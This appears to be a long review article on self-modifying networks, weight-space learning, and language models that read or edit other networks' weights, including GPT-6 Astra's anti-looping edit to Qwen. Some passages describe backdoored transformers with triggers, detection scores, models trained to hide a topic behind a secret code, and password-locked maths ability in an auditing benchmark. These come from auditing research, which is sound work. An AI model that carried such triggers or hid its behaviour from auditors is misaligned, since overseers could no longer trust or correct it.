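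Hope follows these self-modifying layers with a "continuum memory system", a chain of ordinary layers that update at different intervals by a fixed rule. The frequently updated layers hold recent information, and the rarely updated ones hold more lasting knowledge. Hope therefore adds both the self-modifying layers and the memory system to Titans, so any comparison between the complete systems measures their combined effect.

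### What Hope's results come from

Behrouz and colleagues trained each architecture from scratch at two sizes and averaged its accuracy over a set of language and common-sense tests.

| Architecture | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| Transformer | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| Titans | 51.7 | 56.8 |
| Hope | 52.3 | 58.0 |

Hope outperformed DeltaNet by a wide margin, but Titans had already achieved most of that gain. Hope also solved parity and the other string tasks that DeltaNet failed. However, it did much worse than a transformer, which keeps every key and value, at finding particular facts in long texts. In one test with several similar facts hidden in about 16,000 tokens (pieces of text), the transformer scored 61.4, Hope 14.8 and Titans 8.2.

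The paper's most striking results, on continual learning, come from models with no self-modifying layers. In one test, a model learns two unfamiliar languages in succession. Behrouz and colleagues built these models from Llama 3, an existing transformer, by keeping its attention layers and making its other layers update at different speeds. The results support the continuum memory system but are not evidence for self-reference, although the charts also label these models "Hope".

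The best evidence on self-reference comes from experiments that remove one component of Hope at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hope | 12.24 | 58.1 |
| No continuum memory system | 13.04 | 57.3 |
| Keys from fixed weights | 13.77 | 56.9 |
| Values from fixed weights | 13.90 | 55.1 |
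| Queries from fixed weights | 12.19 | 57.4 |

In the rows with fixed keys or values, the content memory can still change, as DeltaNet's fast matrix does. Fixing either raised perplexity more than removing the continuum memory system did, and fixing the values lowered accuracy by three points. This effect is much clearer than any in the 2022 experiments, though the results include no measure of how much they vary between training runs. The last row is puzzling because, according to the description of the architecture, the queries already come from fixed weights.

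It is less clear why the changing keys and values helped, because fixing them also leaves the model with fewer weights that can adapt. A larger content memory might have made up for the loss. Behrouz and colleagues count a memory as self-modifying only if it generates its own target instead of adapting towards a shared one, but the table doesn't compare these two kinds of memory.

### An outside test on images

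Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not part of the Google group, rebuilt Hope's self-modifying layers for image recognition in *VisionHOPE*. Their version uses a single matrix for each memory, as in the formula above, and omits the continuum memory system. It scans an image in four directions, treating each row or column as a chunk, and resets the memories to their initial values for the next image.

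Training the original layers failed early because the numbers grew out of control. The bracketed term in the update can enlarge the memories, which then produce the next key, value and rate, so the growth can compound. Peng and colleagues solved this by capping the learning rate. The cap is lower when the retention factor is closer to 1 and when the key and value are further apart. Together with a second limit, the cap guarantees that no update increases the overall size of a memory. Removing the second limit did not change accuracy.

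They then held some memories fixed while the content memory kept adapting. The figures are accuracies on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Memories that adapt to the image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All five | 82.3 |
| All except learning rate and retention | 82.0 |
| All except key and value | 81.9 |
| Content only | 81.7 |

Self-modification raised accuracy by 0.6 points, or about 300 of the 50,000 test images. For comparison, scanning in one direction instead of four lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The gain is small, and the results, like Hope's, don't include a measure of variation between training runs. But the pattern is consistent, since fixing either pair of memories lowered accuracy and fixing both lowered it further.

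This comparison also addresses the objection about memory size better than the others. In the single-matrix version, every memory is multiplied by the same sequence of brackets, so the product of those brackets, which is one matrix, determines the current state of all five memories. A version in which only the content memory adapts has a product of the same size. Making the other four adaptable therefore adds no independent storage, so extra storage can't explain the 0.6-point difference. The difference is more likely to come from letting stored information affect later updates.

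Peng and colleagues tested a simplified version on a different kind of data, so their small gain does not confirm the larger one that Behrouz and colleagues at Google found on language data.

### Fast weights with a fixed rule

Many newer models change some of their weights as they run without being self-referential in the SRWM's sense. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 language models are an example. Alongside ordinary attention layers, they use Gated DeltaNet layers, which add a retention factor to the delta rule:

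$$W_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Suppose the fast row is [4, 7] and the layer stores the value 6 under the key [1, 0], with a rate $\beta_t$ of 1 and a retention factor $\alpha_t$ of 0.5. The row becomes [6, 3.5]. The 6 replaces the 4, as under the ordinary delta rule, and the unrelated 7 shrinks by half. A factor close to 1 would have left the 7 almost unchanged, so adjusting the factor lets the layer either replace a single value or clear out old information more broadly.

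Slow weights compute the key, value, rate and retention factor from the layer's input. In a deep model, that input depends on what earlier layers have stored, so earlier text influences later updates, but the slow weights themselves never change. A Qwen3.5 model therefore rewrites some of its weights with every token, much as DeltaNet does. When a language model edits a Qwen3.5 model through code, it instead changes the weights learned in training.

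This simpler kind of layer is faster to train. Its keys and values don't depend on its own fast weights, so a computer can calculate them for a whole text at once. The SRWM's step-by-step updates make it slower even in small experiments. In the 2022 games, it processed about 1,700 steps a second, compared with DeltaNet's 2,300.

Unlike in DeltaNet, the fast weights in a test-time training layer can form a whole network. The layer updates them by gradient descent on each new piece of text, but people choose the loss and the update rule in advance. A recent version, In-Place TTT, uses one existing matrix in some of a language model's layers as fast weights and keeps the matrices that feed into it fixed.

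More adaptable weights do not always help. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested In-Place TTT on LongMemEval-S, a set of questions about long conversation histories. The method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight Llama model only from 33.4 to 33.6 per cent. They suspected that it stored irrelevant text as strongly as the passages containing the answers. When they used the known locations of the answers to strengthen the updates for those passages, accuracy rose to 37.8 per cent. Strengthening the updates for irrelevant text instead lowered accuracy to 29.6 per cent.

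Performance evidently depends a great deal on what the network writes into its weights and how strongly. A self-modifying network could learn to make these choices and revise them as it runs, which is the best argument for the approach. But a fixed rule can make them too. Wu and colleagues set the strength of each update by how well the model's activations for a passage predict the words of the question, and this also improved accuracy.

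### Self-reference or memory?

*Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) argues that networks with memory and self-referential networks can represent the same computations. This fits the earlier observation that an SRWM with a single rate could keep its initial matrix fixed and store all its changes separately. A network with fixed weights and enough memory can also change how it learns, by storing information that affects how it handles later inputs. Experiments can therefore show only whether self-reference makes a useful way of learning easier to find or lets a smaller network carry it out, not whether it makes possible something that memory does not.

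A control for self-modification should fix only the weights that produce the updates, as DeltaNet does and as both Hope studies did. Switching off all weight changes would remove the memory along with the self-reference. The control should also match the self-modifying network in the number of independently changing values, the number of trained weights and the amount of computation. The ImageNet comparison comes closest to this and shows a gain of 0.6 points.

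Even a perfectly matched version of that control would not show whether the weights need to change. The parity results suggest they may not, because DeltaNet needed only its own previous output as an extra input. A useful test would be to add the same feedback to Hope with fixed keys and values. If this recovered most of the lost accuracy, the benefit would come from letting stored information influence later updates, however it does so.

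All of these experiments use gradient descent to find good initial weights before the network starts to change itself. *Eliminating Meta Optimization* removes that outside training. Its method keeps a collection of networks that modify their own weights and runs the better-performing ones more often. These networks learned to solve simple choice and control problems, and their self-modifications improved too. Memory alone could not replace self-reference in this method, because no other process changes the weights.

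## What makes weights hard for a learned system to read?

A self-modifying network such as the SRWM can improve its weights without receiving their individual values. But a system has to read weights if it plans changes to itself by working out what its weights do, or if it explains another network. The first difficulty is access, because an ordinary network has no input that lists its weights.

A language model can read a network's weights as text if the list fits in its context window, which is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, had a model with 27 billion weights interpret a small network from a written list of numbers. The model could not read its own weights this way, because even at one token per weight they would fill 27,000 context windows of a million tokens each. A number written in digits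 usually takes several tokens, so the full list would be longer still.

A program can fit more weights into a language model's context window by supplying them as embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model normally makes from text tokens before its first layer. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* calculates the effect for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, a window of 131,072 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding. The window would hold 0.0016 per cent of the model's own weights at one weight per token and 6.71 per cent at 4,096 per token. Even at the higher density, the whole model would need about 15 windows.

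Filling embeddings to capacity may also make them harder to use. Identifying one of Llama's 128,000 tokens takes only about 17 bits, so an ordinary embedding has a lot of spare room, which iter.ca suspects later layers need for their own results. Widening the model doesn't solve the problem either, because doubling the width doubles the size of each embedding but roughly quadruples the number of weights. Similarly, adding outputs to a network adds even more weights to output.

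### Many lists, one function

Even a reader with unlimited room would face an ambiguity. Take a network with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, -x + 3), \qquad y = 3h_1 + 5h_2$$

The network's weights, listed in order, are 2, −1, −1, 3, 3, 5. If the two hidden units trade places and keep their connections, the list becomes −1, 3, 2, −1, 5, 3. Every position in the list now holds a different number, but the output is the same for every input. For $x = 0$, for example, both versions return 15. Averaging the two lists gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 4, 4, and that network returns 8 for the same input. The average of two lists that define the same function can therefore define a different function.

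Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function a network computes. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, or about $10^{158}$, and each further layer multiplies the total by its own number of orderings. Scaling can also change the weights without changing the function. For example, if a ReLU unit has no bias, incoming weights of 2 and −1, and an outgoing weight of 3, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one leaves the function unchanged. *Weight Space Representation Learning via Neural Field Adaptation* (Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2025) points out that networks that compute the same function can therefore have weights that are arbitrarily far apart.

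This is a serious problem for an ordinary network that takes the list as input, because it has to learn separately what a weight means at each position. A better design groups the weights by hidden unit, applies the same function to each group and adds up the results. In the example, the function could multiply a unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight. That gives 6 for one unit and −5 for the other, so the sum is 1 in either order, and it is still 1 after the rescaling. In practice, the network would learn a more complicated function that also uses the biases.

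In deeper networks the groups overlap, because one unit's outgoing weight is another unit's incoming weight. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) describes graph metanetworks, which treat the units as points and the weights as labelled lines between them. Each point repeatedly combines information from its neighbours using the same trained function, so the numbering of the hidden units has no effect. The network's inputs and outputs keep their order, because swapping two pixels or two answer categories would change what the network computes.

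When the units trade places, a reader that predicts the network's accuracy should give the same prediction, a property called invariance. If the reader instead produces a new value for every weight, those values should trade places along with the units, which is called equivariance. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists several designs that build equivariance into their layers, including DWSNets and neural functionals, and *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) shows that such designs have the same expressive power. These designs are part of weight-space learning, a field that uses trained networks as data for training other networks (Han, Wang and colleagues, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, 2026).

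Differences in the order of units can be a problem even for a network that reads only itself, although its own units have a fixed order. A reader has to learn from many examples, and a network provides only one example of itself. If it learns to read from other networks, it has to recognise familiar structures in its own weights even though they appear in a different order.

### From single weights to what they do

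The outgoing weight of 3 in the two-unit network could just as well have been 1.5 if the first unit's other weights were twice as large. A reader therefore can't interpret its value without knowing what the first unit computes. In a deep network, a unit's role depends on everything before and after it, so a reader has to follow calculations through several layers.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tested how much of this a language model can learn. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B to read single-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each. A trained converter turned each row of a weight matrix into one embedding and added a label for the matrix the row came from. The model received a different transformer at every training step, so it could not memorise the answers.

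Kabra and colleagues first trained the model to multiply a matrix by a list of numbers and pick the largest result. Its accuracy stayed at chance for about 2,000 steps, then jumped to around 92 per cent. Without the labels, it never learned the task. They then trained it to carry out a whole block of the small transformer in one pass, and its accuracy got stuck at 45 per cent. The model had learned to ignore the weights and predict the answer from the block's input alone. This works 45.1 per cent of the time because the block adds its result to its input.

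Splitting the work between the language model and ordinary code solved the problem. The model made five passes, one for each matrix multiplication, and the code carried out the steps in between. Together they predicted the outputs of new transformers with 99 per cent accuracy. The result shows that a language model can learn to calculate with weights it receives as input, but not that it can work through a whole network without that help. Code can also do the multiplications exactly, and Kabra and colleagues present this part only as a test of feasibility.

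A learned system can answer many useful questions about a network without following its calculation from input to output. According to Kabra and colleagues, Unterthiner and colleagues used simple statistics of the weights in 2020 to explain at least 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy among small networks. Duszenko and Bielak trained 100,000 small add-ons for the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that an add-on's weights reveal what its training pictures showed.

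Kabra and colleagues then trained a second reader to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons in its MLP?" (the MLP is one block of the transformer). The networks it trained on had deliberate faults, but none had a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears. To test whether the reader could still detect backdoors, they combined its answers into a suspicion score. The table gives the chance that a backdoored network scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

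| Backdoor | Total size of weights | Attention statistics | Language-model reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, disguised from detectors | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Very weak backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The hand-made attention statistics worked best on the attack they suited and failed on two others, while the trained reader did fairly well on all four. The trained reader is still far from practical. In a separate test with triggers at the start, it flagged 94 per cent of backdoored networks but also 20 per cent of clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, more than 95 per cent of those it flagged would be clean.

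Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the reader probably relies more on statistical traces of the backdoor than on an understanding of it. When its training started from the reader that had learned to simulate transformers, its combined score fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Kabra and colleagues also did not check whether a smaller network trained on the same faults would do as well, so it is unclear how much the language model contributes.

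### Reading a change instead of a network

Large models are too big for these methods, but the difference between two versions of a large model may be small enough. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often for a narrow purpose. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, keeps the original weights fixed and adds to each matrix the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 16 needs 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

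Comparing versions of one model also removes ambiguity about the order of units, because every version inherits the original's order. LoRA, which stores a weight change as the product of two thin matrices, has another ambiguity because different pairs of matrices can give the same product, just as 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 do. Singular value decomposition largely removes this ambiguity by rewriting the product as a list of independent directions, ranked by strength.

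The readers in *LoRAcles* are language models that take such directions as embeddings and answer questions about the change. To train them, the researchers fine-tuned up to 100,000 models on small sets of documents and asked the readers about those documents. *LoRAcle*, a similar reader for a coding model, was tested on 181 fine-tuned models that it had not seen. Its loss in predicting the right answers was 1.80 with the correct directions, 2.49 with random numbers and 2.68 with the directions of a different model. Since the loss was higher with another model's directions than with random numbers, the reader must have been using the directions it received. However, the *LoRAcles* readers often make things up, and they detect only the most prominent changes.

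Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained one LoRA that attaches to a fine-tuned model and makes it describe how it has changed, without taking the weights as input. Each fine-tuned model had been trained to bring up a particular topic only when a prompt began with a secret code. They trained the LoRA on 4,660 of these models, then asked 100 others, without the code, what topic they had been trained on. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the LoRA and 1.21 without it.

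This ability was narrow. The same add-on scored only 1.25 at describing models that had learned a news story, and an add-on trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Another version, trained to name the first three digits of the secret code, got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suspect that this task is harder in principle. A model can reveal its topic by producing the hidden behaviour, but to reveal the code it would have to run its own check backwards, which is like recovering a password from the program that verifies it.

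In this method, the model describes a change to itself, but it may not be reading its weights. The weights' values do not appear in its activations. Changing the weights does change the activations, and the add-on may have learned to describe those changes. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the add-on works on weights or activations, and whether it could make the original model answer questions about itself.

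*Introspection Adapters* (2026) extends the approach to more varied behaviours, including solving mathematics problems correctly only if given a password. But there are few examples to train on. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained such an add-on on 520 fine-tuned models, and it memorised them within 300 steps. They created more examples by averaging the weights of pairs of models and combining their descriptions.

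The add-on was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide their behaviour. The averaged examples raised the share of correct self-descriptions by 4.7 percentage points, or 31 per cent, which implies an increase from about 15 to about 20 per cent.

Averaging works here because the models share an origin, unlike the two orderings of the small network above, whose average computed something else. Boëlle and colleagues write that attaching the reader to the model naturally enforces permutation invariance. That seems too strong, because the add-on would no longer fit if someone reordered the model's hidden units. The method avoids the symmetry only because fine-tuning doesn't change their order.

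### Language models given the numbers

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model can read weights without being trained to do so. They gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a network trained to play a simple video game. Without tools, the model identified the game as Breakout with 99 per cent confidence. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that the model named the right game for all four networks in this test and the right shape for three networks that generate pictures.

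The game networks were unusually easy to read. The prompt labelled their inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each input corresponded to one square of a 10-by-10 grid. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) shows that three lines of code reveal much the same information. The code takes the first layer, which has 16,000 of the 17,253 weights, measures the overall size of the weights attached to each of the 500 inputs, and plots the results on the grid. For Breakout, the player appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, which a reader can recognise without following the rest of the calculation.

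Ahmed (2026) removed most of these clues in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Claude Opus 5.5 received image classifiers with about 125,000 weights as plain text, with no tools and no category names. Many image networks keep a running record of how much their activations vary, which by default starts at 1 and retains 90 per cent of its old value at each training step. Claude correctly inferred from values near 0.729, or $0.9^3$, that one network had trained for about three steps.

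Claude did worse at identifying what the networks were for. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it correctly named the collection and found that the output weights separate vehicles from animals. After Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude found the two groups in their new positions but named the categories in their usual order, and all nine pairs it interpreted were wrong. It also described a classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs. One of that network's features responded most strongly to trees, but Claude labelled the output that feature favoured "frog".

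Ahmed concludes that the model combined accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers with memories of famous datasets. The renumbering test supports this well, though Ahmed ran it only once. It is less clear whether Claude could have traced the middle layers under better conditions. It had no calculator, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader. Ahmed suggests repeating the tests with Python, which would help separate poor understanding from slow arithmetic.

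No reader in these experiments received a list of its own weights. GPT-6 Astra, Claude, and the Qwen model from Kabra and colleagues read much smaller networks, and the LoRAcles read changes to other models. The models from Goel and colleagues came closest, but they described only their own fine-tuning.

### What each shortcut discards

No reader can take in a large network whole, so each method leaves something out. Statistical summaries lose the arrangement of the weights. Ahmed showed how much this matters by shuffling the values within each matrix or list of a CIFAR-10 network. Each array kept the same values, and so the same average and overall size, but the network's accuracy dropped from 82.36 to 7.78 per cent, which is below chance. A reader given only those statistics could not have told the two networks apart. More detailed summaries, such as Goedecke's 500 numbers, preserve more,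 but someone has to know in advance which details to keep.

Low-rank differences preserve the arrangement but leave out the original model. They work well for narrow fine-tuning because, as *Watch the Weights* reports, the strongest directions of a change correspond to newly acquired behaviours. Other fine-tuning changes every weight, and those changes may not reduce to a few directions. Goel and colleagues' add-on for Qwen3-4B did worse on fully fine-tuned models. The approach is of little use for the original model, because training started from random numbers and the difference from them is about as large and complicated as the model itself.

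A coordinate query, as in Schmidhuber's 1993 design, returns the exact value of any single weight, but reading a large network this way is slow. At 1,000 queries a second, reading 27 billion weights would take about 312 days, and the reader would still have to remember what it had found. In practice, it has to sample, and a sample can be misleading. In one of Ahmed's tests, Claude looked at 10 of a network's 78 hidden units and concluded that the evidence for its answer decreased steadily from the top row of the image to the bottom. Across all 78 units, the evidence was strongest in the second row.

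Code tools are the most flexible option. A Python program can load every weight, calculate any summary and run the network, so the only information lost is what the model's code leaves out of the output. The model therefore needs to know what to compute. Takehi and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra use Python on three small language models with 7.2 million weights each, and it correctly identified every attention head that copies earlier text. But Maier notes that it used a published method that human researchers had developed for finding such heads.

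Even with the right questions, reading the weights may not be the best way to learn about a network. Takehi and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter the user). It failed all four attempts when it had only the weights, but was right about all three pairs when it could see which words the models attended to in texts it chose. Guessing would do as well one time in eight, so this is weak evidence, but running a network is an obvious way to avoid tracing its calculations by hand. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Takehi and colleagues' summary does not clearly distinguish reading raw weights from using programs. This distinction also matters for self-reading, because the language model in Fan and colleagues' experiments could access its own weights only through Python.

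## Can a language model improve another network by editing its weights?

Takehi and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to change networks and write new ones, which they call weight-space programming. The language model works out what a network's weights compute, or should compute, and sets new values through reasoning and code, without gradient training. Astra edited the smallest networks as text and wrote Python programs to calculate the new weights for larger ones.

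### Small networks given as text

In one test, a network with 172,000 weights drove a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a strip. According to Maier, it failed in all 256 attempts. Astra had no tools and received the weights as text and a recording of one failed attempt. It changed about 6,000 weights (3.5 per cent), and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. This result comes from one edit on one task.

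Astra also wrote networks of about 20,000 weights from scratch for three simple video games. It had the rules but could not test the networks. Its Breakout network averaged 517 points, while a network trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, averaged 25. The PPO network scored slightly higher in Asterix (55 to 53) and much higher in Seaquest (89 to 53).

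Astra made these weights easier to write by first devising a rule for playing and then translating it into a network. In Breakout, the rule is to calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there. If the paddle is at $p$ and the ball will land at $b$, a network can score "right" as $b - p$ and "left" as $p - b$ and choose the higher score. The weights for this step are all 1 or −1. Maier points out that there is no comparison with the same rule written as ordinary code, which would be the obvious test. The game scores are therefore better evidence of the quality of the rule than of Astra's understanding of trained weights.

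Astra used Python to write a network with 1.5 million weights to play Go on a 9-by-9 board. The network played against a PPO network of the same size that had trained on 20.5 million games. Astra's network won 26 to 43 per cent of the games when Astra could not run it while writing it, and 70 to 79 per cent when Astra could run it 50 times.

### A model stuck in loops

The best-known experiment concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with 873 million weights. In thinking mode, it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its developers warn that it is prone to repeating itself endlessly. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and only 7.9 per cent were correct.

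Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen better at mathematics. Astra had a Python session containing the weights and could make 50 evaluation requests, each of which could run Qwen on hundreds of practice problems, but it could not use gradients. The prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the session took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage.

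| Test | Original model | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (% correct) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions (% correct) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers reaching the token limit (%) | 93.0 | 33.1 |

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs from the released logs how Astra derived the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing one example of productive reasoning and one of reasoning that went in circles. It ran Qwen on all eight texts and recorded the hidden states, the lists of 1,024 numbers that Qwen computes for each token at a given layer. Astra then subtracted the average hidden state for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, $u$, is a direction in which the hidden state shifts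 when the model loops.

### Editing along a direction

Each layer of Qwen contains a block of 3,584 units followed by a matrix $W$ with one column per unit. The block multiplies each column by its unit's activation and adds the results to the hidden state. A column that points partly along $u$ therefore pushes the model towards looping whenever its unit has a positive activation.

Astra chose 64 columns in each of two layers and changed them by the formula

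$$W' = W - 6\,uu^\top W$$

For a single column $w$, this means $w' = w - 6(u \cdot w)\,u$, where $u \cdot w$ is the component of $w$ along $u$.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, with $u = [0.6, 0.8]$ and $w = [2, 1]$. Then $u \cdot w = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. The edit subtracts $6 \times 2 = 12$ times $u$, or $[7.2, 9.6]$, from $w$, which leaves $w' = [-5.2, -8.6]$. The new column's component along $u$ is $0.6 \times (-5.2) + 0.8 \times (-8.6) = -10$, which is −5 times the old one. The component at right angles to $u$, along $[0.8, -0.6]$, stays at 1. If the unit's activation is 0.5, its column used to move the hidden state by 1 towards looping and now moves it by 5 away from it.

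A strength of 1 instead of 6 would have set the component along $u$ to zero. Astra tried several strengths on practice problems, using a fresh batch each time.

| Edit to the two layers | Practice problems correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| Every column, strength 1 | 33 |
| Every column, strength 2 | 43 |
| Every column, strength 3 | 48 |
| Random direction | 12.5 |
| 64 columns per layer, strength 6 | 55 |

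Higher strengths probably helped because other layers also push the hidden state along $u$, and a reversed column can cancel some of that. Measurements in *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) fit this explanation. During loops, the cosine between the hidden state and $u$ in the first edited layer fell from 0.21 to 0.07 after the edit (1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Syed also found that the 64 units write about 40 to 56 per cent more along $u$ in looping text than in answers that finish, so the edit pushes harder when the model is looping.

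An outside program could have the same effect by adding the right multiple of $u$ to the hidden state at every token. Researchers call this activation steering, and *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) argues that the Astra edit is a special case of it. Goedecke similarly argues that a competent human researcher would have followed the same steps.

Much of the search didn't need a language model. Astra found $u$ in 15 minutes, but took about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. Barry replaced the eight-hour step with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Its solution is the smallest set of adjustments that pushes the hidden state away from $u$ on looping text and hardly moves it on productive text. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 on both kinds of text, and a second has an activation of 2 on looping text and 0 on productive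 text. Adjusting the first unit's column would change the hidden state on both kinds of text, so the program adjusts only the second unit's column.

Barry's program took about a minute to solve and changed an eighth as many weights as Astra had. The edited model scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, and Astra's edit scored 50.9 in the same tests. The score was 47.8 when a script computed the direction from Qwen's own output. ZhiW likewise found that Astra's short written examples gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. Astra's most valuable contributions may therefore have been the four pairs of texts and its choice of layers, which Barry's program reused.

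### Repairing a fault or adding an ability

Most of the sixfold gain in mathematics came from the model finishing its answers instead of looping, rather than from better mathematical ability. When Takehi and colleagues tried the same procedure on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, its score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

The unedited Qwen model can also avoid the loops with thinking mode off, which is its default setting. Syed measured 41.0 per cent on MATH-500 this way. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a re-run that gave 44 to 52 per cent with the same token limit as the main experiment. The edited model's 48.1 per cent is within that range. With thinking off, the edited model scored 37.2 per cent in Syed's tests, so the edit didn't improve its mathematics in that mode.

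The gain was large mostly because the original model was failing so badly. The edit still made a broken mode usable, and it also improved instruction following, which Astra had not practised on.

### Sixteen searches

Takehi and colleagues ran one search for each number of evaluation requests, and more requests did not always help. According to Maier, the search with 25 requests reached only 14.1 per cent on MATH-500. On IFEval it reached 39.9 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent for the search with ten requests.

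Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested reliability more thoroughly in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*. They had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B for seven benchmarks each, and added two more searches for mathematics on the smaller model. Each of the 16 searches allowed 50 requests. At the end of each, Astra chose either an edited version or the original weights, without having seen the held-out problems.

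The smallest edit produced the largest gain in mathematics, raising accuracy on MATH-500 from 8.35 to 37.80 per cent by changing 1,023 values in one column of the last layer. Astra averaged the weights that Qwen uses to score words such as "Wait", "However" and "Maybe", then subtracted the average for words such as "Therefore", "So" and "Next". It subtracted the resulting direction $u$ from the column of unit 507. If that unit's activation is 2, for example, the edit moves the hidden state by $-2u$, which makes "Wait" less likely and "Therefore" more likely. Astra computed $u$ from the weights alone, rather than from hidden states as in the earlier experiment.

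| Mathematics search | Values changed | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

All three searches edited the same matrix, so the differences between them come from how they changed it. Some of the variation may come from their instructions, because the second search had to concentrate on loops until it had used 46 of its 50 requests, while the other two had a broader goal from the start.

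In six of the 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights. These decisions look sensible, because the rejected edits would have changed held-out accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.0 points. Scores during the search were a poor guide to held-out accuracy. One rejected edit to the 9B model gained 29.69 points on practice problems but lost 0.35 on MATH-500. The unedited 9B model scored 54.69 per cent on the practice problems and 97.70 per cent on MATH-500, so the practice conditions were evidently much harder or allowed less time to finish.

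The 9B model gained 3.03 points on SciBench (a set of science problems), 1.85 on instruction following and 1.54 on scientific programming, where it solved one more task out of 65. Hu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model had less room to improve. That explains the result in mathematics, but not on medical questions, where the 9B model scored only 34.57 per cent and Astra found no useful edit. The small model scored 10.57 per cent on the same questions and also gained almost nothing. Evidently, an edit doesn't help just because a model scores low, and the model must also have a fault that an edit can fix.

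The transfer results suggest that several of the successful edits repaired the same fault. The mathematics edit raised the small model's SciBench score by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 points from the edit Astra designed for SciBench. If the edits had taught the model mathematics or science, each would more likely have helped most on its own subject.

### Gradient descent on the same fault

None of these experiments compared Astra's edits with ordinary training on equally few weights, but Syed made this comparison. Syed first had Qwen3.5-0.8B solve training problems with thinking off, then turned its correct answers into examples in which thinking ends. Syed then found the weights with the largest gradients on these examples and trained only those.

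Training 140 weights raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4 to 39.0 per cent with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Training 1,398 weights raised it to 42.9 per cent, and about 68 per cent of answers finished, up from one or two out of 500 before training. Fifty examples and two minutes of training on one GPU were enough. Training 1,398 weights in random positions hardly helped (16.3 per cent), but training 139,750 in random positions worked as well as training chosen ones. An edit of about that size, such as Astra's, is therefore not small for this problem, even though it covers less than 0.02 per cent of the model.

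Most of the 140 weights act like biases. Qwen's layers have no biases, but a few of the numbers they compute are nearly the same for every token. One of these numbers averages 2.24, so adding 0.1 to a weight that multiplies it adds about 0.22 to the hidden state at every token, much as a bias would. Gradient descent found a constant push towards finishing, whereas the strength of Astra's push depends on the text.

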